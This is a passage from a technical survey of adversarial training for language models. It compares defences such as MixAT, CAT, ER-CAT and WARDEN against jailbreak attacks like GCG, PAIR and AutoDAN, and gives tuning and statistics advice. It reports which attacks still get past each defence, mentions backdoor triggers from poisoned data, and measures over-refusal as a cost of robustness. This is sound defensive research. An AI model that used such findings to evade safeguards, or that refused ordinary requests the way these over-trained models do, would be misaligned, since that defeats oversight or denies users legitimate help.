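| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 54.5 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Rephrasings only | 56.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 55.8 | 54.3 | 74.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT with GCG | 55.9 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
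| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 58.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 81.1 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 70.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 79.7 | 72.4 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Rephrasings only | 80.8 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
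| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 80.7 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

R2D2 blocked every GCG attack, but for 77.5% of requests, at least one other attack succeeded. MixAT resisted the full set of attacks far better than training on either embedding perturbations or rephrasings alone. With 40 requests, an attack success rate of 15% means six successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 29%. The gap between MixAT and CAT is much larger than this uncertainty, but many of the smaller differences are not.

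How MixAT combines rephrasings and embedding perturbations also seems to matter. When Dékány and colleagues trained on the two in separate batches, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama-3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. Generating all the altered requests in advance from the original model was worse still for Llama-3, at 52.5%. In experiments with synonyms, Ivgi and Berant also found that attacking the current model during training worked better than generating the attacks in advance.

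How useful a model remains after MixAT training depends heavily on the measure. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT lowered MMLU by less than half a point, but the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. XSTest requests are deliberately difficult, and the model still answered 90% of the 40 everyday requests. But its MT-Bench score fell by 15 points, so the damage went beyond refusing difficult requests.

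Dékány and colleagues say MixAT offers the best balance between robustness and usefulness. The XSTest results support this for Zephyr, where MixAT answered more requests than CAT and was much more robust. On Llama-3, MixAT answered fewer requests than CAT, so some of its extra robustness may come from refusing more requests in general.

Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix made Zephyr more robust but increased training time from about two hours to 16. It also reduced the share of XSTest requests answered from 74.0% to 56.4%.

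The strength of the defence can be changed after training as well. These methods leave the model's original weights $W_0$ fixed and train a small correction $AB$, so one can scale the correction by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

For MixAT on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept the model robust with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the model refused too often.

Results for PAIR aren't comparable across papers. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 60% success rate against R2D2 and 10% against their own Zephyr model. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of both and found the reverse ranking, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the Zephyr model. PAIR uses a second model to write its prompts, so its success depends on that model and on chance as well as on the target. Dékány and colleagues also drew ten answers per request from the MixAT-trained Llama-3. Raising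 the sampling temperature barely changed the average success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten was harmful.

### Why embedding perturbations might protect against altered text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain this transfer mathematically for a much simpler model, which consists of an embedding matrix $W$ and one attention layer without the usual softmax. Its prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ that all follow one linear rule $y=w^\top x$, followed by a new $x$. The model has to predict the new $y$ from the examples alone.

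Training perturbs each embedded example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples before they are embedded, each by up to $\rho$, which stands in for adding text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches or shrinks its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ increases the denominator, which lowers the bound. Unequal singular values raise the bound, because the largest ones dominate the numerator while only the smallest appears in the denominator. The next table gives the value of $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ for two embedding matrices.

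| Singular values | $\epsilon=0$ | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 257 | 15.1 | 1.0 |

This explains how training on embedding perturbations can protect against changes to the input, but it proves nothing about a full chat model. The result is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that the error itself falls as the radius grows. The proof also replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound and assumes a particular weight initialization. Its attacker changes embeddings continuously, whereas a jailbreak has to consist of real tokens. Training also determines $W$, so changing the radius may also change its singular values.

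The constant term $O(1)$ also hides what happens when $\epsilon$ is very large. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, every prediction then shrinks towards zero, whatever the examples in the prompt. Much like a chat model that refuses everything, such a model is robust to attack but useless. Its error is the variance of the correct answers.

Fu and Wang turned the observation about singular values into a training method, ER-CAT. It adds a penalty to CAT's loss that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close to their mean $\bar\sigma$:

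$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested it on six models with six attacks, four that add tokens and two that rewrite the request. Each attack targeted 100 harmful requests, and they sampled five answers to each. To measure usefulness, they had a judge model compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model, correcting for length. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks and the share of comparisons each model won, both in per cent.

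| Model | Attack success, ordinary | CAT | ER-CAT | Comparisons won, ordinary | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
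| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT reduced answer quality far more than one would expect from exam scores. Mistral's win rate in comparisons fell from 91% to 16%. In the earlier experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, an older version of the same model had lost less than four points on MMLU after CAT.

Only some of the results support Fu and Wang's conclusion that ER-CAT offers a better balance than CAT. ER-CAT preserved much more usefulness on Vicuna, and it halved attack success on Llama-2 with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, it did worse than CAT on both averages.

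Besides adding the new penalty, Fu and Wang lowered the weight of the loss on harmful requests from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself explain the better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. Varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness. They suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients masks the effect. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that evening out the singular values improves a chat model.

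### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all altered requests, so a few very damaging ones may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the same attacks but change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst weighted average that stays within a set distance of equal weights. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $n$, the main term becomes

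$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 29% of the weight at $\tau=10$, 48% at $\tau=2$ and 95% at $\tau=0.5$. One version of WARDEN learns $\tau$ along with the model, and the other recomputes the best value at every step.

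Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests, presented plainly and with human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table shows, in per cent, the average attack success rate and the share of 40 everyday requests answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success, equal weights | Learned $\tau$ | Recomputed $\tau$ | Harmless answered, equal weights | Learned $\tau$ | Recomputed $\tau$ |
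|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

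Reweighting lowered attack success wherever the base method had left room for improvement. The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. On Zephyr, attack success fell by a similar amount, but the model refused about half of the harmless requests. The MMLU score again didn't reflect these refusals, falling by less than two points. The version of Llama-3 that blocked every attack refused more than a third of the everyday requests.

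The gain on Mistral depended on adjusting $\tau$ during training. With a fixed $\tau$, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with equal weights. Either the wrong amount of reweighting does harm, or results vary considerably between training runs. The tests also didn't include PAIR or TAP, which often succeeded against CAT in Dékány and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

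### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors in a model's hidden layers instead of the input embeddings. Stephen Casper and colleagues, and Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, developed it in 2024. Dékány and colleagues found it hard to tune. At least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests to their most robust Zephyr version, and its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four answers. A released Llama-3 model did better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests, and it answered 63.6% of XSTest requests. When Dékány and colleagues retrained it with the public code, attacks succeeded on 67.5%.

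Unlike searching for altered text, perturbing hidden layers doesn't require the defender to find an input that causes the failure. This advantage matters most when a behaviour appears only after a secret trigger. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training can leave such behaviour in place. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the hidden-layer perturbations used by Casper and colleagues in some cases made a model more likely to forget triggers planted through poisoned training data.

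## Choosing the settings

The settings of adversarial training interact, so it helps to choose them in a fixed order: the goal, the perturbation, the radius, the number of inner steps, the loss weights, how training starts and when it stops. For example, doubling the number of inner steps can also double how far the perturbation can reach, so anyone who tunes the steps before the radius will probably have to tune the steps again. Testing the model on attacks left out of training is worthwhile only after all these settings are chosen.

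### The goal and the perturbation

Practitioners who want higher clean accuracy can perturb the embeddings, which takes only a few extra passes through the model, and choose the settings by accuracy on unaltered validation texts. Those who want the model to withstand an attack first need to write down the change and its limits, such as "replace up to 10% of the words in a review with listed synonyms". For this goal, Altinisik and colleagues recommend augmentation or searched replacements. Long embedding perturbations also protected BERT and are an alternative when a search would take too long.

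A robustness goal also needs a minimum clean accuracy, set before the results are known. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE. Average accuracy under the three attacks was 22.9% after ordinary training, 26.8% after PGD and 27.3% after FreeLB. PGD lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.1%, while FreeLB lowered it only to 92.2%. A limit of one point of lost clean accuracy would have ruled out that version of PGD.

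### Radius per token and per text

Miyato and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation over the whole text. If a text has $T$ words and the perturbation has length $\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per word is

$$r_{\text{rms}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt T}$$

The same $\epsilon$ therefore disturbs each word much more in a short text than in a long one. The table shows the effect of their IMDB value of 5 on texts of average length from two datasets. The third column compares the change per word with the typical length of a word vector, which is about 16 for the 256-dimensional IMDB embeddings and 23 for the 512-dimensional Rotten Tomatoes embeddings.

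| Text | Change per word at $\epsilon=5$ | Share of vector length | $\epsilon$ for a change of 0.32 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB review, 239 words | 0.32 | 2.0% | 5.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes snippet, 20 words | 1.12 | 4.9% | 1.4 |

Miyato and colleagues avoided this problem between datasets by tuning $\epsilon$ on each one. The problem remains within a dataset, because a 20-word IMDB review gets the same total perturbation as a long one. For the longest reviews, they perturbed only the first and last 400 words, which gives a change of about 0.18 per word.

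A per-token radius $r$ limits each word's change separately, so it means the same thing in a snippet and a long review. It also forces the search to spread the change across words, whereas a whole-text limit lets the search put the entire change on one influential word. A per-token radius is therefore easier to reuse on a new dataset, but it may be a poor model of an attacker who replaces one word with a distant one.

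Even a per-token radius depends on the scale of the embeddings. A more portable choice is a fraction of the distance between neighbouring words:

$$r=c\cdot d$$

Here $d$ is the median distance from a word's vector to the nearest other word. If $c$ is well below 1, the region around most words contains no other word, which suits regularisation. Around 1, the region starts to include other words, some of which may change the label. For "great" in the adversarially trained IMDB model, the nearest neighbour was about 9 away, so a change of 0.32 corresponds to $c\approx0.04$. A reasonable first sweep is $c$ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training moves the embeddings, so it is worth measuring $d$ again at the end. This advice is inferred from the geometry, and experiments would have to show whether the best $c$ varies less between datasets than the best $\epsilon$.

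Raw radii from different papers are not comparable, because they limit different things:

- Miyato and colleagues' 5 limits the whole text, after normalising the embeddings.
- Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested FreeLB within a radius of $0.01\lVert X\rVert$, or 1% of the length of all the text's embeddings joined together. On Miyato and colleagues' IMDB embeddings, this would be about 0.16 per word.
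- The 0.00001 in SMART limits each coordinate. In a 768-dimensional embedding, it allows a change of about 0.0003 per token.
- The 0.05 that Fu and Wang used for chat models limits each token.

The relative radius in the second item is a good compromise when word distances are awkward to compute. $\lVert X\rVert$ grows with both the number of words and the scale of the embeddings, so a radius set as a fixed fraction of it remains comparable when either changes.

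The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy has the same direction across experiments, but its details vary. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues lengthened each PGD step on SST-2, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until training failed to converge. FreeLB tolerated longer steps. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues lengthened their method's steps from 0.01 to 0.02, accuracy rose under TextFooler but fell under TextBugger and BAE, so a radius tuned against one attack may be wrong for another.

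### Inner steps at a fixed reach

Testing whether extra steps help in themselves requires reducing the step size $\alpha$ as the number of steps $K$ grows, so that the total reach, $K\alpha$, stays the same. Zhu, Liu and colleagues fixed $K\alpha$ at 0.4 and ran PGD with two to seven steps. Robust accuracy was highest with five and six steps.

They suspect that too many steps make the model overfit to the perturbations used in training. The result comes from one model on one dataset, so the difference between five steps and seven may be chance. It still supports starting with about five steps for robustness. Two or three steps were enough for clean accuracy in the main FreeLB experiments.

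Running a long search on a few hundred texts shows whether the search used in training is too weak. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starting points on RoBERTa and got almost the same final loss each time. They then used 2,000 steps to measure robustness. If the short training search raises the loss nearly as much as the long one at the same radius, more steps will add little. If it raises the loss only half as much, it is better to add steps before increasing the radius. The exact threshold for adding steps is a matter of judgement.

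### Counting the passes

A convenient unit of compute is one forward and backward pass on one text, which is what ordinary training uses per example. A forward pass alone takes about a third of that. Discrete search uses mostly forward passes, one for each altered text it tries. In Zhu, Gu and colleagues' tests, TextFooler needed an average of 73 forward passes through an ordinary BERT model per SST-2 sentence and 714 per IMDB review.

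The table shows the estimated compute for three training epochs, relative to ordinary training, based on these counts. The estimates in the last two rows assume the model trains on both the original and the altered texts.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| One-step perturbation plus clean loss | 2 | 2 |
| FreeLB, $K$ steps | $K$ | $K$ |
| PGD, $K$ steps | $K+1$ | $K+1$ |
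| Word search once, before training | 10 | 81 |
| Word search in every epoch | 26 | 240 |

Measured times for the gradient methods roughly match the predicted ones. At five steps, PGD should take 1.2 times as long as FreeLB, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues' timings give ratios of 1.15 on SST-2 and 1.32 on QNLI. Times for search methods vary more because a search can test many replacements in one batch and training may alter only some of the texts.

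Search also gets slower as training succeeds, because a robust model takes longer to fool. In tests by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, TextFooler needed 1,629 model runs per IMDB review against the most robust model, more than twice as many as against ordinary BERT. Optimising tokens takes even more computation. The main attack used by Howe and colleagues tests 128 candidates per step, so 64 steps require about 8,200 forward passes for one text.

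The count is worth checking by timing a few batches of each method. Howe and colleagues had to adjust some of their published compute figures by hand because of a bug in the code that estimated them.

Suppose there is enough computation for 100 ordinary training runs on IMDB, each with three epochs over 25,000 reviews. A plan for FreeLB with three steps could look like this:

| Use | Calculation | Cost |
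|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, five seeds | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Five radii, two seeds each | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| Chosen radius, five new seeds | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| Random-noise control, five seeds | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| Ordinary augmentation with twice as much text, five seeds | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| TextFooler on 100 reviews for each of these 20 final models | 20 × 0.7 | 14 |
| Reserve for failed runs | | 11 |

The plan allocates more of the budget to controls and repeated runs than to the radius sweep. A single training run with a word search in every epoch would use more than twice the entire budget.

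### Weights on the clean and adversarial losses

PGD trains only on the perturbed text, so it seems to give the clean loss no weight. Zhu, Liu and colleagues show that the clean loss is still there. If step $i$ moves the embeddings by $\delta_i=\alpha g_i$, where $g_i$ is the current gradient, it raises the loss by about $g_i\cdot\delta_i=\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2/\alpha$. Adding up $K$ steps gives

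$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_K)\approx L(x)+\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$$

The first term is the clean loss and the second is the adversarial part. If each step counts as one unit, their weights are 1 and $K$. FreeLB (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) averages the loss over the steps, so early steps count more often than late ones and the weights become 1 and $(K+1)/2$. The lower adversarial weight explains why FreeLB preserved clean accuracy better at the same step size.

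Because FreeLB never trains on the result of its last step, its adversarial weight is closer to $(K-1)/2$. With three steps, the weight is 1 instead of 2, compared with 3 for PGD. Adding a separate clean loss to three-step PGD changes its clean-to-adversarial ratio from 1:3 to 2:3. These ratios are based on the number of steps, not the size of the losses. When every step has the same length $\alpha$, as in most implementations, the adversarial part is about $K\alpha$ times the average gradient length, so splitting the same distance into more steps hardly changes the balance.

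The adaptive method trains on a reweighted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;L\Big(\theta,\;x+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\delta_i,\;y\Big),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ to raise the loss and the model's parameters to lower it. With equal weights and $\beta=K$, this is ordinary PGD. The next table gives the results for BERT in per cent, averaged over the same three attacks, and the changes in percentage points.

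| Dataset and base method | Clean, base | Change | Under attack, base | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PGD | 89.1 | −0.1 | 26.8 | +3.8 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 92.2 | −0.6 | 27.3 | +4.6 |
| QNLI, PGD | 87.0 | +0.9 | 23.9 | +1.2 |
| QNLI, FreeLB | 89.6 | +0.1 | 23.0 | +2.8 |
| IMDB, PGD | 90.4 | +0.1 | 33.4 | +0.7 |
| IMDB, FreeLB | 92.1 | −0.3 | 36.5 | +1.1 |
| AG's News, PGD | 90.8 | +0.3 | 42.7 | +1.2 |
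| AG's News, FreeLB | 91.2 | −0.1 | 34.5 | +0.9 |

Adaptive weighting increased average robustness in every row with little effect on clean accuracy. The gains are clearest on SST-2. The small gains on IMDB and AG's News could be due to chance, since Zhu, Liu and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs. The table omits a third method they tested, TA-VAT, because three of its QNLI figures match SST-2 figures in the same columns to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Adaptive weighting added 1 to 3% to PGD's training time and 18 to 20% to FreeLB's.

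Zhu, Liu and colleagues describe the method as an explicit way to balance clean and adversarial loss, but they fixed $\beta$, the setting that controls this balance, at $K$ for PGD and $(K+1)/2$ for FreeLB. Training learned only how much each step contributes. They also start every step's weight at 1, although the weights should add up to 1, and the published algorithm never rescales them. Without rescaling, the perturbation would start $K$ times as long as PGD's, and part of the gain could come from the larger radius. It therefore seems sensible to try a few values of $\beta$, or of an ordinary weight on the clean loss, before adding learned weights.

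### Dropout and the start of training

Dropout and adversarial training both regularise the model, so the best dropout rate may be lower when they are combined. Miyato and colleagues got the best results by applying dropout to the embeddings before computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation was computed for the input the network received. With several inner steps, the same dropout mask should be used at every step, as in FreeLB.

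An untrained model gives the search for adversarial examples little useful guidance. Howe and colleagues, with their classifiers, and Jia and colleagues, with their certified LSTM, both trained on clean data first and then gradually made the task harder. For embedding perturbations, a simple version is to train normally for one epoch, then raise the radius linearly to its full value over the next. The length of this ramp is a guess to adjust from the curves. Defining it in updates rather than as a fraction of the run keeps a shorter run from facing strong attacks sooner.

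When training reuses altered texts, the older ones gradually stop representing the current model's mistakes. Howe and colleagues ranked their pool by a mix of loss and recency, and halved an example's chance of selection about every 140 places down the ranking. They report no comparison with other rates, so this one is only a starting value.

Chat models also need cut-offs that limit how far the losses on harmful requests can fall. Fu and Wang chose looser cut-offs than those in the original CAT experiments to preserve usefulness. If the model answers fewer harmless requests while the loss on harmful ones keeps falling, the cut-off is probably too low.

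### Reading the curves and stopping

We recommend plotting the clean and adversarial losses on both training and validation texts, and keeping the validation radius and number of steps the same for every run, even if the training settings differ. Otherwise a model trained with a tiny radius would appear robust because its test was easier. Miyato and colleagues compared adversarial and virtual adversarial training at the same radius of 5, although the best training radius differed between the two.

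| Setting | Sign of too little | Sign of too much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | Adversarial loss is almost the same as clean loss | Clean training loss stays high, or both losses stay near the level of guessing (0.69 for two balanced classes) | Experiments for failed convergence, inference for the rest |
| Inner steps | Training perturbations stop raising the loss, but a longer search still finds large rises | Loss barely changes during the last steps | Experiments on images for too few, inference for too many |
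| Weight on adversarial loss | Clean loss falls while adversarial loss stays high | Adversarial loss falls while clean training accuracy drops | Inference |
| Attack strength during the ramp | The attack almost never succeeds, so new examples add little | Both losses jump when the attack gets stronger and do not recover | Experiment for too weak, inference for too strong |
| Training time | Both validation losses are still falling | Adversarial loss falls on training texts but rises on validation texts | Experiment |

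For virtual adversarial training, the corresponding sign of too much weight is a divergence near zero together with a high loss on labelled texts. This would fit Miyato and colleagues' explanation of their failure on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset.

Saving the model regularly lets you choose the version that does best on the measure fixed at the start. Clean accuracy and robustness may peak at different times. In Zhu, Gu and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy was still improving slowly late in a ten-epoch run, so stopping at the first peak in clean accuracy can give up some robustness. Attacking every saved version with a word search takes too long, so a practical compromise is to track the embedding loss throughout and run the search on a few promising versions.

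### Noise in the selection

For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ texts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 17.9% error rate on one split of Rotten Tomatoes, with 1,066 test snippets, is 1.2 percentage points, so a half-point improvement there means little. For a 7.39% error rate on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, the standard error is 0.17 points, and a half-point improvement is about three standard errors. But the validation set used to choose settings is usually smaller than the IMDB test set. With 1,000 validation reviews and the same 7.39% error rate, the standard error is 0.8 points.

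Two models tested on the same texts share some of this noise. If exactly one of them is right on $m$ of the $n$ texts, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt m/n$. With 85 such texts out of 1,066, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a one-point difference is still weak evidence.

Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.2 points. The highest-scoring setting will look, on average, 1.8 points better than it is. Picking the best of several seeds has the same effect. On RTE, the standard deviation between ordinary RoBERTa runs was 1.7 points, so the best of five runs is on average about 2 points above the mean. Comparing that run with a single baseline run would, on average, show a gain close to FreeLB's 2.5 points, even though both runs used the same training method.

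Zhu, Cheng and colleagues avoided this error on GLUE by reporting medians of five runs. On CommonsenseQA, however, they reported the highest accuracies among all their models. This selection may be one reason why a gain of 1.2 points on the development set shrank to 0.1 on the test set.

The number of seeds should depend on how much results vary between them. For $n$ runs per method with standard deviation $s$, the difference between the means has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. On IMDB, where $s$ was about 0.1 in the LSTM experiments, five runs per method are plenty to detect a half-point gain. On RTE, a one-point gain would need about 23 runs per method to reach two standard errors. The chosen setting should then be run again with new seeds and evaluated on the test set once. Failed runs should be reported too, because a median hides them. One of five PGD runs on STS-B failed to converge,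 which matters to anyone who plans to train only one model.

### Controls and unseen attacks

The baseline should get as much tuning as the adversarial method, and its dropout rate should be tuned separately. Each of the other controls tests a simpler explanation for the result.

| Control | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds for every method | The gain is within normal variation | Experiments |
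| Random noise of the same length, with the same number of passes | Any disturbance or extra training would have helped | Experiments for noise, inference for matching the passes |
| Ordinary augmentation with as many extra texts | The benefit comes from more varied text | Experiments |
| A stronger attack than the one used in training | The model resists only weak searches | Experiments |
| An attack with other replacements or another kind of change | The model has learned the training attack's habits | Experiments |

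The choice of attack can change which method looks best. Zhu, Gu and colleagues also tested their SST-2 models with PSO, an attack that searches over combinations of replacements. The table compares percentage accuracy under TextFooler and PSO.

| Training | TextFooler | PSO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Augmentation with searched replacements | 46.7 | 31.4 |
| FreeLB | 42.7 | 27.8 |
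| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| GAT, 1 step | 45.8 | 29.9 |
| GAT, 30 steps | 52.5 | 39.7 |

Under TextFooler, GAT with one step appears to match FreeLB++ with 50 steps, which would save a great deal of computation. Under PSO, however, GAT is 8.5 points worse than FreeLB++. Plain augmentation beats both under TextFooler but also falls well behind FreeLB++ under PSO. Someone who tested only with TextFooler would choose a method that needs less computation and overestimate its protection.

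Generating training texts with the test attack can make the results even more misleading. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues added texts altered by TextFooler to the training data for their adaptive version of PGD, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5% on SST-2 and from 16.8% to 45.3% on QNLI. They warn that switching to another attack may not remove this advantage, because many attacks use the same lists of replacement words. At least one test should therefore take its replacement words from a different source, and another should use a different kind of change, such as typing errors.
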